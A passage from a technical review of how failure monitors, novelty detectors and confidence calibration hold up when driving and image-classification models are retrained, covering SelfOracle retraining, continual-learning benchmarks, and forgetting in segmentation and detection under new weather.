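Stocco and Tonella compare two ways of retraining. One of them, rebalancing, drops some of the well-reconstructed images and duplicates the likely false alarms. In one example, it reduces 2,314 ordinary frames to 1,157 and doubles 26 likely false alarms to 52, which gives a training set of 1,209. When false alarms are common, the duplicates can make the set larger than it was before.

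The alternative, weighted retraining, adds no images. It multiplies each image's error by a weight w_i that grows with how badly the current monitor rebuilds that image, and training minimises

L = Σ w_i e(x_i)

If each image's weight equalled its error, an image with an error of 400 would have four times the weight of one with an error of 100 and contribute sixteen times as much to the loss.

Retraining could make the monitor worse at rebuilding scenes it already knew. To measure this, Stocco and Tonella take the set S of images whose error was below the threshold before retraining and calculate

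CF = average over S of |e_before(x) − e_after(x)|

For the monitor that compresses each image to 16 numbers and trains on mean squared error, weighted retraining gave average forgetting values between 32 and 55, compared with alarm thresholds between 253 and 326. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so better reconstruction of an image counts as forgetting just as much as worse reconstruction. The average also doesn't show how many images crossed the threshold. On a stretch of one track, rebalancing caused false alarms in many cases where the monitor had correctly raised no alarm, while weighted retraining affected its behavior on familiar scenes less.

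The measure also leaves out the forgetting that matters most for safety, which is losing the ability to detect dangerous scenes. A monitor of this type detects them by rebuilding them badly, so one that learned to rebuild every image perfectly would never raise an alarm. Stocco and Tonella checked for this in separate tests by measuring recall, the share of failures that the monitor predicts.

### Results on three simulated tracks

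The tests used the Udacity simulator's Lake, Jungle and Mountain tracks, with no other vehicles on the road. For each track, Stocco and Tonella trained a driving network on ten sunny laps and a monitor on one of those laps. They ran the car in sunshine to collect likely false alarms, retrained the monitor once, and ran the car in sunshine again to count the alarms that remained. To measure recall, they increased the rain until the car crashed or left the road, and checked for an alarm in the three seconds before each failure.

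The table shows the results of weighted retraining, with lateral deviation as the signal, for a monitor that compresses each image to 16 numbers. Its variational training loss adds a term that keeps similar images close together in compressed form.

| Track | Likely false alarms before | Likely false alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 142 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
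| Jungle | 190 | 0 | 59% | 84% |
| Mountain | 116 | 0 | 61% | 90% |
| Average | 149 | 3 | 73% | 91% |

Rebalancing did nearly as well in this configuration, with an average of 9 false alarms and a recall of 90%.

In a sunny run of 2,700 frames, the length used in one of the paper's examples, 149 false alarms are a rate of 5.5% and 3 are a rate of 0.1%. If 1 case in 1,000 preceded a failure, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from about 1% to about 45%. This estimate is rough because it combines false alarms per frame with recall per failure, but it suggests how much retraining on ordinary driving could improve a monitor.

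Much of that gain depends on the threshold. A threshold at the 95th percentile allows alarms on about 5% of normal frames, so the original 149 alarms were close to the expected number. The framework calls for a new threshold after retraining, but both evaluations used the old one. Resetting it to the 95th percentile would again raise alarms on about 5% of sunny frames. The new threshold would probably be lower and might catch more failures, but the published results don't show how many.

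It is also unclear why recall rose. The retraining used only sunny images and did not directly train the monitor to reconstruct rainy scenes less accurately. It also added up to 50 passes through the data, and the study has no comparison monitor trained for as long on the original, unweighted images. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

Not every configuration improved. On the Jungle track, weighted retraining cut false alarms from 178 to 119 for a monitor that compressed images to 2 numbers and trained on mean squared error, but recall fell from 36% to 28%. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, still rose slightly, from 43% to 44%, because that share rose from 56% to 100%. Choosing between the two versions by F1 alone would therefore favor the one that missed more failures. On the Mountain track, the same small monitor's recall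 fell further, from 61% to 42%, when it was retrained on rebalanced data with dropout variance as the signal.

No monitor with 8 or 16 numbers lost recall on any track, so the losses may occur only in very small monitors. But the tests also appear to be small. Every recall figure for the Jungle track after retraining is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 failures, so a fall of eight percentage points would mean missing two more. The figures from before retraining, such as 27% and 59%, do not fit a total of 25, so the two sets of failures probably differed. These uncertainties apply to the gains as well as the losses.

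The study used rain only to test whether the monitor still raised alarms, so the monitor never had to learn that rain had become acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can correct a monitor's mistakes on rare scenes in familiar weather, but not that it can teach a monitor to accept new weather. A winter update would be harder, because the monitor would have to accept ordinary snow and still raise an alarm in snow that the car cannot handle.

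### When the driving model changes too

Stocco and Tonella retrain only the monitor. If conditions change so much that the car repeatedly drives badly, their framework takes the driving model out of service for retraining. They did not test how well the monitor matches the retrained driving model.

Suppose an update enables the car to drive well in snow, but the monitor still raises alarms there. Because the car stays near the centre of its lane, these alarms count as likely false. Retraining then correctly makes the monitor raise fewer alarms in snow.

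If the same update has made the car worse on clear nights, the method is much less useful. The monitor rebuilds night images well, so it raises no alarm while the car drifts from the centre of the road. The framework can recognise these moments as likely missed failures, but it only stores them for later evaluation. Training on them in the usual way would teach the autoencoder to rebuild them even better. The method can therefore remove alarms that are no longer needed after the driving model improves, but it has no direct way to add alarms when the model gets worse. As a possible remedy when examples of failure are available, Stocco and Tonella suggest a loss that pushes normal and dangerous images apart.

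Experiments with deliberately damaged driving models suggest how serious this gap could be. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) introduced defects into driving networks, a technique called mutation testing. Such a defect resembles a bad update because the car drives worse although the images look the same. Their monitor calculates how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of normal driving. On average, it anticipated 85% more of the failures caused by defects than SelfOracle did.

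This kind of monitor uses the driving network's internal workings, so an update may change the monitor's scores even on scenes that the car handles as well as before. Novelty scores taken from inside a classifier have the same problem. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that monitors may not need access to the internals. Advani compared monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. For a model that maps the road's lanes, a monitor that used only the model's outputs scored 0.825, against 0.780 for one that used its internal features. For a model that plans the car's path, a monitor that used the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command scored 0.924, against 0.868 for one that used internal features.

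SelfOracle uses only the camera image, not the driving model's internals or outputs. ThirdEye may therefore do better because it has any information at all about what the driving model does with the image, and the model's outputs might provide enough of that information. Outputs usually keep the same format after an update, so a monitor that uses them would be easier to reuse, but the developer would still have to check that the same outputs precede failure in the new version.

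In at least one case, researchers retrained the driving system and the monitor together. Richter and Roy used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar camera images, so that their robot could slow down when it encountered them. They then recorded images in new buildings and retrained both the autoencoder and the driving system on them. According to Kuhn, the robot then recognised those buildings as familiar and drove faster in them without additional collisions. The evidence comes from a limited set of indoor scenes, in which a new building often looked drastically different, for example because its floor was another colour. New conditions on a road are often harder to tell from old ones.

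### A car that is confidently wrong

Stocco and Tonella's method treats an alarm as probably false if the car was driving well, which it judges by how close the car stays to the centre of its lane and how little its steering angle varies. But a car can meet both criteria while heading towards a pedestrian it has not detected. If the monitor raises an alarm and the pedestrian then steps out of the way, the method labels the images as likely false alarms and adds them to the training data. Weighted retraining then emphasises the images that the monitor rebuilds worst. After enough such encounters, the monitor could learn not to raise alarms for people on unlit roads.

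This could not happen in the experiments, because there was nobody else on the tracks. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge the general problem that a monitor may become less sensitive if the car behaves reasonably on inputs that should count as anomalies. They report that this problem did not arise in their tests, where the monitor detected most failures both before and after retraining.

Repeated retraining could make the problem worse. After one round, the monitor no longer raises alarms on scenes it has wrongly learned to accept, so those scenes are unlikely to come up for review in the next round. Stocco and Tonella recommend keeping an archive of older images so that the monitor does not overfit to the newest ones. But an archive of normal driving would not restore lost alarms. To detect lost alarms, the developer would need to keep recordings of known failures and run every new version of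 the monitor on them.

### Using collisions as labels

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a collision within a set number of seconds. It uses the messages that pass between the perception, prediction, planning and control modules of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, rather than the car's apparent confidence. The training labels come from CARLA, a driving simulator that records whether a collision follows. Near misses are labeled safe, but every crash is labeled a crash however smoothly the car was driving, so a confidently wrong driving system cannot train the monitor to miss the crash.

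The monitor also goes through repeated rounds of retraining. In each round, a search program uses the monitor's current errors to find new traffic situations, runs them in the simulator and adds them to the training data. If D_r stands for the records available in round r and N_r for the new ones,

D_{r+1} = D_r ∪ N_r

This is replay that keeps all earlier examples, which should protect the monitor against forgetting older cases. On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, the search led to F1 scores up to 13.2 points higher than random sampling or a search for collisions alone did. With false alarms held at 5%, the monitor's recall was 37.8 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's in one setting and 29.8 points higher in the other. It typically gave 2.8 to 4.2 seconds of warning.

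A false-alarm rate of 5% would still be too high for ordinary driving. If 1 window in 1,000 preceded a collision, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every collision. Search programs also find dangerous situations far more often than drivers encounter them, so a monitor trained on their results may need a new threshold before release.

Apollo itself stays the same from round to round. If a developer updated it, some situations that used to end in a crash no longer would, and others might start to. Keeping all the accumulated records would then preserve wrong labels. But each record includes the settings of the simulated situation, so the developer could rerun them all with the new version. This would take simulation time, but not the months of new driving needed to collect disengagements like those in the BMW study.

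Nobody can repeat a situation exactly on real roads. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports nine rounds of real-world navigation and retraining, in which a "fear" signal and a threshold determined when an expert took over. The car learned to pass behind an obstacle vehicle instead of stopping. Better driving does not show that the signal still warns before the remaining failures, and a developer would have to test that again for each new version.

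## Benchmark tests: recognising unfamiliar inputs and doubtful predictions after updates

Retesting a monitor for every new version of a driving system takes new drives or simulations. Image classifiers, networks that assign a whole photograph to one class, are much easier to experiment on. Researchers train a classifier in stages and check after each stage whether its warning signals still work. They have mostly studied two signals: a score for how unfamiliar an image is, and the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

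### Known, unseen and forgotten images

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, tested novelty detectors on classifiers that keep learning new classes. After each stage they sorted the test images into three sets. Write M_t for the classifier after stage t, y for an image's correct class and k for the stage that introduces this class:

- known: k ≤ t and M_t(x) = y
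- unseen: k > t
- forgotten: k < t, M_k(x) = y and M_t(x) ≠ y

A photograph of a bus counts as unseen until the training stage that introduces buses. After that, it counts as known as long as the classifier labels it correctly, and as forgotten if a later stage causes the classifier to mislabel it.

These sets exclude images from learned classes that the classifier has never got right, although those are failures just as much as forgotten images are. The forgotten set also compares the current classifier with the one from just after the image's own stage, rather than with the version deployed before the latest update. If the classifier starts getting a stage 1 image wrong after stage 2, the image still counts as forgotten after stage 9, even though the version in service after stage 8 also got it wrong. The set therefore shows accumulated loss, and the latest update may have caused only a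 small part of it.

The harder of the two test sequences used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, which the researchers divided into ten stages of 20 classes. They compared plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new classes, with two remedies for forgetting (distillation and a penalty on weight change). Average accuracy at the end was 38% with plain fine-tuning, 69% with distillation and 62% with the penalty. Each stage had its own output layer, and the researchers specified which one to use for each test image, whereas a deployed system would have to infer the right layer.

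### Four novelty detectors

All four detectors give each image a score that should be higher for known images than for unseen ones. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The score is the largest of these probabilities. ODIN uses the same score, but first alters the image slightly and divides the logits by a constant to widen the gap in scores between known and unseen images.

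The Mahalanobis detector uses features, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. For every class c it stores the average feature vector μ_c, along with one covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread around these averages. The distance between an image with features f and class c is

d_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

An image far from every class counts as novel. The fourth detector is a variational autoencoder, a separate network like the one in SelfOracle, the driving monitor.

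Aljundi and colleagues compared the detectors by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. If three known images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unseen ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. But it can stay the same while all the scores drift, and a threshold chosen before the update would then produce too many alarms or too few.

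After nine of the ten stages, novelty detection using softmax confidence had an AUC of 64% for images from earlier stages with plain fine-tuning, 75% with the weight penalty and 77% with distillation. For images from the most recent stage, plain fine-tuning did best, with 80%, against 74% for the penalty and 77% for distillation. The penalty and distillation make new classes harder to learn and also worsen novelty detection on those classes.

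The known set contains only images that the classifier still labels correctly. An AUC of 64% therefore means that, in more than a third of pairs, the detector rates an unseen image as more familiar than one of these old images. Fine-tuning had damaged the warning signal even where predictions stayed correct, which in a car would cause false alarms.

### Why stored statistics go stale

The Mahalanobis detector and the autoencoder did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet than the two detectors that use output probabilities. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average features for each class when the network learns that class. Later training changes the features, but the developer no longer has the old images and so cannot recompute the averages.

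Suppose the detector uses a single feature and has stored an average of 10 and a variance of 4 for buses. A bus photograph with a feature value of 11 has a distance of 1²/4 = 0.25. If later training moves that value to 16, the distance grows to 6²/4 = 9. An unseen object with a value of 12 has a distance of only 1, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the bus. The classifier may still label the bus correctly, because its output layer can change along with the features.

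The autoencoder forgets for the same reason as any other network trained in stages. In the other test sequence, eight datasets ranging from flowers and birds to letters and house numbers, it did reasonably well on the first dataset and then quickly got worse.

Methods that protect a classifier's outputs also help detectors that use the output probabilities, but they may do little to protect the features. When Aljundi and colleagues trained the network with a method that combines replay with distillation of the output probabilities, the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the features, performed close to chance. They suspect that the method kept the probabilities stable at the expense of the features.

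### Forgotten images as missed failures

A monitor should flag a forgotten image, because the classifier now gets it wrong. Aljundi and colleagues measure how well softmax confidence separates forgotten images from known ones using the detection error, the lowest error rate any threshold can achieve. Guessing gives about 50%. The table shows the results on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training method | Error after stage 2 | Error after stage 10 |
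|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.3% | 36.4% |
| Replay, 25 stored images per class | 21.3% | 30.8% |
| Distillation | 20.6% | 17.9% |
| Penalty on weight change | 15.4% | 16.3% |

The replay results come from a harder setting, where all classes share one output layer, so the increase in that row is more informative than the absolute values.

In plots of the features, forgotten images had moved from their own class's cluster to the edges of the wrong one. Images near a boundary tend to get low confidence, which at first distinguishes them from images the network gets right. But further training also changes how the network represents the images it still gets right. After the first stage, known images have much larger feature vectors than unseen ones, which gives them larger logits and higher confidence. In later stages this difference disappears, so forgotten images become harder to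 tell apart from correctly classified ones. Distillation and the weight penalty limit these changes, which would explain why error rates barely rose with those methods.

Confidence is even less useful for telling forgotten images from unseen ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the detection error for softmax confidence was between 48% and 50% with every method that gave each stage its own output layer. A developer therefore couldn't tell from an alarm whether to collect labels for a new class or bring back stored images of an old one. On the eight separate datasets, ODIN's error was below 5% at the last check, but the unseen images came from different collections. Footage of the same roads in new weather is probably closer to the harder Tiny ImageNet test.

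Aljundi and colleagues also tried to avoid stale averages by using the output layer's weights instead, since training keeps those weights up to date. Their better version raised the average AUC from 71.0% to 72.8% with plain fine-tuning and from 80.3% to 81.6% with distillation. But its error in separating forgotten from known images was higher than that of softmax confidence, at 20.4% against 17.1% with distillation and 20.6% against 14.5% with the weight penalty. It therefore improved novelty detection but was worse than softmax confidence at detecting failures, which fits Guérin and colleagues' finding that the two tasks differ.

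### A comparison of more than 450 combinations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether these results hold more widely. It combines 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors and adds three techniques that prepare the classifier for unfamiliar images during training. The tests use CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, divided into 5, 10 or 20 stages.

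The next table gives the AUC of softmax confidence for four of the training methods. "Full retraining" uses all the old and new data at every stage, and the "growing network" adds new parts for new classes. Accuracy is measured on all classes learned so far and averaged over the stages.

| Training method | Accuracy, 10 stages | AUC, 5 stages | AUC, 10 stages | AUC, 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
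| Full retraining | 76% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Replay | 54% | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Distillation | 46% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| Growing network | 60% | 64% | 58% | 54% |

Dividing the same data into more stages makes novelty detection worse unless the developer retrains on all the data. The growing network classifies images more accurately than replay or distillation but gives worse warnings than either, so a more accurate update method does not necessarily give better warnings.

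The simplest detectors, such as the largest probability or the largest logit, were again the most reliable across training methods. Mahalanobis distance scored much lower in almost all settings. It did best with iCaRL, a method that stores examples and classifies each image by the nearest class average, and even did better there than with full retraining. This may be because iCaRL's training keeps class averages meaningful, and Mahalanobis distance also uses them.

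Training the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on extra images had mixed effects. With ten stages and 300,000 such images, the AUC for replay rose from 64.8% to 71.7%, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The same technique lowered iCaRL's accuracy by 33 points and its AUC by 8 points.

Stored statistics also stay valid if the old features never change. In *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) give each training stage its own small modules and output layer on top of a fixed pretrained network, and later training does not change them. A novelty detector on each output layer scores how familiar the image is. The layer with the highest score makes the prediction, and if every score is low, the system rejects the image. The system needs no stored images and matched or outperformed a version that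 relied on them. For the car, such a detector could select the modules trained for snow without anyone specifying the weather. But the frozen parts cannot improve with new data, and the system grows with every update.

### Are older classes harder to recognise?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty detection separately for older and more recent classes. Its method also starts from a fixed pretrained network and stores no old images. For each stage, training adds a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, with matching keys that represent the stage's typical features. All stages share one classifier. In an October 2026 test with five stages, unseen images were much harder to separate from older classes than from recent ones.

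They describe the problem as old images being mistaken for unseen ones. Their measure is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% true positives, which shows how much two sets of scores overlap. It does not count how many old images a deployed monitor would reject, because that depends on the monitor's own threshold. The known set includes every test image from the learned classes, even those the classifier now gets wrong, so for a monitor meant to predict failures, some of the rejections counted as errors are correct.

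Their remedy changes how sharply the classifier responds to each feature. It replaces a feature value z with a row of responses from bell-shaped curves, whose centres c lie a distance s apart:

φ = exp(−(z − c)² / (2(αs)²))

The factor α sets the width of the curves. At a distance s from the centre, a curve with α = 1 gives a response of 0.61, while one with α = 0.5 gives 0.14. Narrow curves can separate images whose features differ slightly, but they are more sensitive to harmless variation within a class. The task-adaptive classifier therefore gives old stages narrow curves and recent stages wide ones. With five stages and a minimum of 0.5, the values of α from oldest to newest are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. During use, the system finds the key most similar to the image and applies the width for that key's stage. It also multiplies the classifier's confidence by this similarity, rescaled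 to lie between 0 and 1. For example, an image with a confidence of 0.8 and a rescaled similarity of 0.75 gets a score of 0.6.

On CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the adaptive widths lowered the average false-positive rate from 63.5% to 58.0%, and adding the similarity lowered it to 55.8%. AUC rose from 82.0% to 84.4%, and accuracy hardly changed. The gains were smaller on ImageNet-R, where one class can include cartoons, sketches and origami. With 40 stages, the false-positive rate fell only from 44.8% to 44.0%, while accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 72.4%. Even the 55.8% rate on CUB-200 is far too high for a car. A car's perception model might also gain as little as on ImageNet-R, because pedestrians vary greatly in appearance too.

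The formula for the widths is harder to use outside benchmarks because, from the second stage on, each width depends on the total number of stages. A developer planning an update usually does not know how many more the model will need.

In earlier results, whether older classes are at a disadvantage seems to depend on the training method and on which images count as known. In Aljundi and colleagues' retrained networks, plain fine-tuning gave an average AUC of 66.1% on earlier stages and 81.6% on the most recent one. With distillation, the gap almost vanished (79.7% against 80.5%). With 25 stored images per class, older classes did better (78.4% against 70.5%). Their known set leaves out misclassified images, so the old images that remain may be the easiest ones.

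### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Confidence can also warn of errors on familiar images. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever confidence is below 0.7. For this threshold to keep its meaning after an update, the classifier has to stay calibrated, so that 70% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

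ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 75% are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.55 and 50% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A classifier can have a low calibration error without being accurate. For example, a classifier that is right 10% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. Opposite errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the predictions at a confidence of 0.9 are for old classes and are correct 80% of the time, while the other half are for new classes and are always correct. The bin shows no error, even though the classifier is overconfident on the old classes. Average accuracy can hide a loss at unlit crossings in the same way.

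The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give the top class a probability of 0.87. With T = 2 they become (2, 1, 0), and the probability falls to 0.67. The prediction stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the logits, but a monitor that flags probabilities below 0.7 would now flag it. The developer chooses the T that gives the correct classes the highest probability on images held back from training.

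Temperature scaling makes a confidence threshold meaningful again, but it does little to help a monitor distinguish correct predictions from errors. With two classes, a single temperature does not change how images rank by confidence. With more classes the ranking can change, but the method is not designed to make it better at separating errors from correct predictions.

### Calibration after each update

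If the old images are gone, the developer can tune the temperature only on images from the newest stage. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing some held-back images from every stage and tuning on those too, a method called replayed calibration. On CIFAR-100 split into ten stages, a network trained with replay had a calibration error of 38.4%. Temperature scaling on the newest images reduced it to 23.7%, and adding the stored images reduced it to 14.6%.

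These improvements came with a drop in accuracy from 40.4% to 23.2% and then to 15.3%. Temperature scaling on its own cannot change a prediction, but Li and colleagues left the learned temperature in place while the network trained on later stages, so it affected what the network learned. Removing the temperature before each update would avoid this effect. But in a test of a related method that adds an extra output layer, removing that layer before further training made the network forget everything it had learned in the first stage.

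Their results on satellite images were more encouraging. Vector scaling, which adjusts each logit separately, raised the calibration error from 11.1% to 15.1% when they tuned it only on the newest images. When they tuned it with stored images, it reduced the error to 4.7%, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.0%.

In one of their tests, the inputs change while the set of possible answers stays the same. The network learned to predict the best action from frames of five Atari games, one game after another. Compared with plain fine-tuning, replay raised accuracy from 20.6% to 29.3% but made the network's confidence less reliable, raising calibration error from 34.6% to 48.9%. Using stored images, temperature scaling lowered this error only to 41.1%, while vector scaling lowered it to 13.8%.

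### Calibration without held-back old images

Holding back stored images for calibration leaves fewer for training. In one test in *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025), setting aside a quarter of the stored images reduced average accuracy from 56.3% to 53.6%. Tuning the temperature on stored images that the network has already trained on does not work. The network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the best temperature for them is very low and makes the network even more confident.

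The T-CIL method makes these images harder by adding small changes that push the network towards a wrong class y′:

x_adv = x − ε sign(∇_x L(x, y′))

The gradient shows how each pixel affects the loss L for the wrong class y′, and ε sets the size of the change. For an image from an old stage, y′ is the class whose average features are nearest, so the network makes a mistake easily; for an image from the newest stage, y′ is the farthest class. The method searches for the ε at which the altered new images give the same temperature as held-back new images. It then applies that ε to all the stored images and tunes the final temperature on them.

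On CIFAR-100, T-CIL reduced the calibration error from 27.7% to 5.7%, compared with 16.3% for ordinary temperature scaling on new images. This result depended heavily on the choice of target classes. Always using the nearest class gave an error of 16.4%, and always using the farthest gave 14.5%. T-CIL helped with most training methods, but on Tiny ImageNet it raised the error of one that already rescales the logits from 11.0% to 11.4%.

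T-CIL assumes that the network is less accurate on old data than on new data. That was true in these tests, where the gap reached 60 percentage points after ten stages. But a car's detector could well remain more accurate on clear nights than in the snow it has just learned about. The method would then make the clear-night images too hard and lower confidence more than it should.

Yun, Choi and Han (*MT-CC*, October 2026) found that no single temperature suits a network trained in stages. After ten stages on CIFAR-100, the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger for older classes than for the newest ones. Overconfidence also grew with the margin, the difference between the two largest logits, so it was greatest on the predictions that looked safest. In a network trained on all classes at once, overconfidence did not increase with the margin.

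MT-CC therefore uses two temperatures, one for each of two groups of images. A small network assigns each image to a group based on the margin, the total probability of the old classes, the total probability of the new classes and the full list of probabilities. An additional loss term keeps each group's average confidence close to its accuracy. The groups do not correspond exactly to old and new classes. The average error was 4.5% with the learned groups and 6.0% when the researchers gave the system the true division into old and new.

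The three studies report the following calibration errors on CIFAR-100 with replay and ten stages:

| Study | No correction | One temperature, newest images only | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 38.4% | 23.7% | 14.6% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 27.7% | 16.3% | 5.7% |
| Yun and colleagues | 27.6% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

Li and colleagues measured the error at the end of training and used a different network, so their row is not directly comparable with the others. The other two studies average the error over the stages, so their figures don't show how it grows. MT-CC's error was 2.2% after the first stage and 8.0% after the tenth.

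In Yun and colleagues' own tests, T-CIL's error was 6.0%, so most of the improvement comes from its altered images, which MT-CC also uses. Without them, MT-CC's error on CIFAR-100 was 16.0%, almost the same as with ordinary temperature scaling. The second temperature matters more on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, where it reduced the error from 24.3% to 21.3% even without the altered images.

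Better protection against forgetting reduces the error before any correction is applied. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, storing 20,000 images instead of 5,000 reduced the uncorrected error from 30.0% to 16.4%. A transformer, a different type of network, reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with an uncorrected error of only 6.2%. Ordinary temperature scaling raised this slightly to 6.4%, while MT-CC reduced it to 4.6%.

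### Rejected too often and trusted too much

Udayangani and colleagues found that monitors confuse old inputs with unfamiliar ones, which suggests that confidence on old inputs is too low. Yun and colleagues found that confidence on old classes is too high. The findings are compatible because the first study compared old images with unseen ones, while the second compared confidence with accuracy.

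Suppose that before an update, a classifier has an average confidence of 0.9 on an old class and is right 90% of the time. After the update, its average confidence is 0.7 and it is right 50% of the time. If its average confidence on unfamiliar images is 0.6, the old class's average is now much closer to theirs, and a threshold that separates the two groups will reject more old images. Yet the classifier's confidence on the old class now exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The monitor can therefore flag some old images that the classifier gets right and miss others that it gets wrong.

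Aljundi and colleagues observed both kinds of damage in the same networks, which were updated by plain fine-tuning. Old images that the classifier still got right looked less familiar, and forgotten images became harder to distinguish from the ones it still got right. The researchers did not measure calibration error, and neither of the two 2026 studies measured both problems on one network.

If the monitor uses a single score and a fixed threshold, reducing missed failures can increase false alarms, and vice versa. A higher temperature for old classes reduces overconfidence but pushes more correct predictions below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to accept them lets through more errors and more unseen objects. To reduce both false alarms and missed failures, the monitor needs a better way to separate right from wrong predictions within the old classes. After an update, a developer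 should therefore measure this separation directly, along with AUC against unseen inputs and calibration error.

All of these experiments used image classification with artificial stages, and nearly all added new classes at each stage. Snow arrives gradually and leaves the classes unchanged. Only the Atari test resembles this, and even there the switch between games was abrupt. An object detector also has to find objects before it can classify them. If it misses a pedestrian, it may report nothing for that part of the image, leaving no confidence score to calibrate.

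## Benchmark tests: what perception models forget when retrained

Researchers measure what a car's perception model forgets by training it in one condition, then in another, and scoring it again in the first. They mostly use object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and segmentation models, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person.

### Scores before and after a change of weather

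The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union. If a person covers 100 pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as "person", 80 of them correctly, the two areas share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 80/120, or 67%. Researchers average this over all classes.

In *Principles of Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, Kalb (2024) trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes recorded by day in dry weather. The network scored 72.0% on Cityscapes. Kalb then trained copies of it on rain, fog, snow or night images from ACDC, another collection with the same 19 classes.

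| New condition | Score there before update | Score there after update | Cityscapes score after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30.4% | 57.7% | 38.8% |
| Snow | 23.1% | 62.3% | 42.2% |
| Fog | 33.4% | 69.0% | 44.0% |
| Night | 10.5% | 43.6% | 45.9% |

Each update lowered the network's Cityscapes score by 26 to 33 points. The original network performed worst on night images, but training on them lowered the score the least. A developer therefore can't use a deployed model's performance in a new condition to predict how much the model will forget when updated.

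These networks started from random weights, which makes forgetting worse. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving Under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) started with a network pretrained on a large photograph collection and treated all of ACDC as one condition. The network's Cityscapes score fell from 61.5% to 41.6%.

They also trained a network on simulated clear days, then night, fog, rain and overcast skies. By the end, its score on clear days had fallen from 83.6% to 74.8%. It scored only 29.5% at night, compared with 77.8% for a network trained on night images alone. The night result is the closest of all these to the loss that the developer in the snow example fears, since training on daytime footage in other weather erased most of the network's performance at night. An object detector trained on day and then night images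 lost less, with its daytime score falling from 36.2 to 28.8 out of 100.

Mirza, Masana and colleagues ran an earlier test of detectors in *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions*, using the KITTI collection of German driving scenes. They added artificial fog with 30 metres of visibility, then very heavy rain, then snow. The detector scored 91.7 in clear weather. After each update they report only the average score over the conditions met so far, not the separate clear-weather score, but the averages limit how high or low that score could be.

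The original detector averaged 58.9 over clear weather and fog. Full training on fog raised the average only to 59.4, so the detector lost almost as much in clear weather as it gained in fog. After a single pass through the fog images, the average was 34.0. Its clear-weather score therefore fell by at least 23.7 points, from 91.7 to at most 68.0, which would be the score if it had scored zero in fog.

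### Changes in the first layers

To find out where the forgetting happens, Kalb ran Cityscapes images through the updated network up to a certain layer, then through the old network's remaining layers. If the combined network scores as well as the old network alone, the update has left the layers before the join usable. Repeating the test at every layer shows where the damage begins.

After a change of weather, forgetting begins in the first few layers, which respond to simple features such as colours and edges. The combined network did much better when the join came a little later, after the first large block of layers, so the old network could still use many of the more abstract features.

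Kalb compared the images to find out why training on night images did the least damage. Average brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, is 83 for Cityscapes, 60 for night, 110 for rain, 131 for fog and 132 for snow. Night images are the closest to Cityscapes in both brightness and amount of fine detail, and either similarity could explain the result. To test the two explanations separately, Kalb changed how the network first learned Cityscapes, then updated it without any protection against forgetting. The table shows how many points the network lost on Cityscapes.

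| First training | Lost after night | Lost after rain | Lost after fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.1 | 33.2 | 28.0 |
| Blurred images | 23.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Pretraining on photographs | 19.1 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
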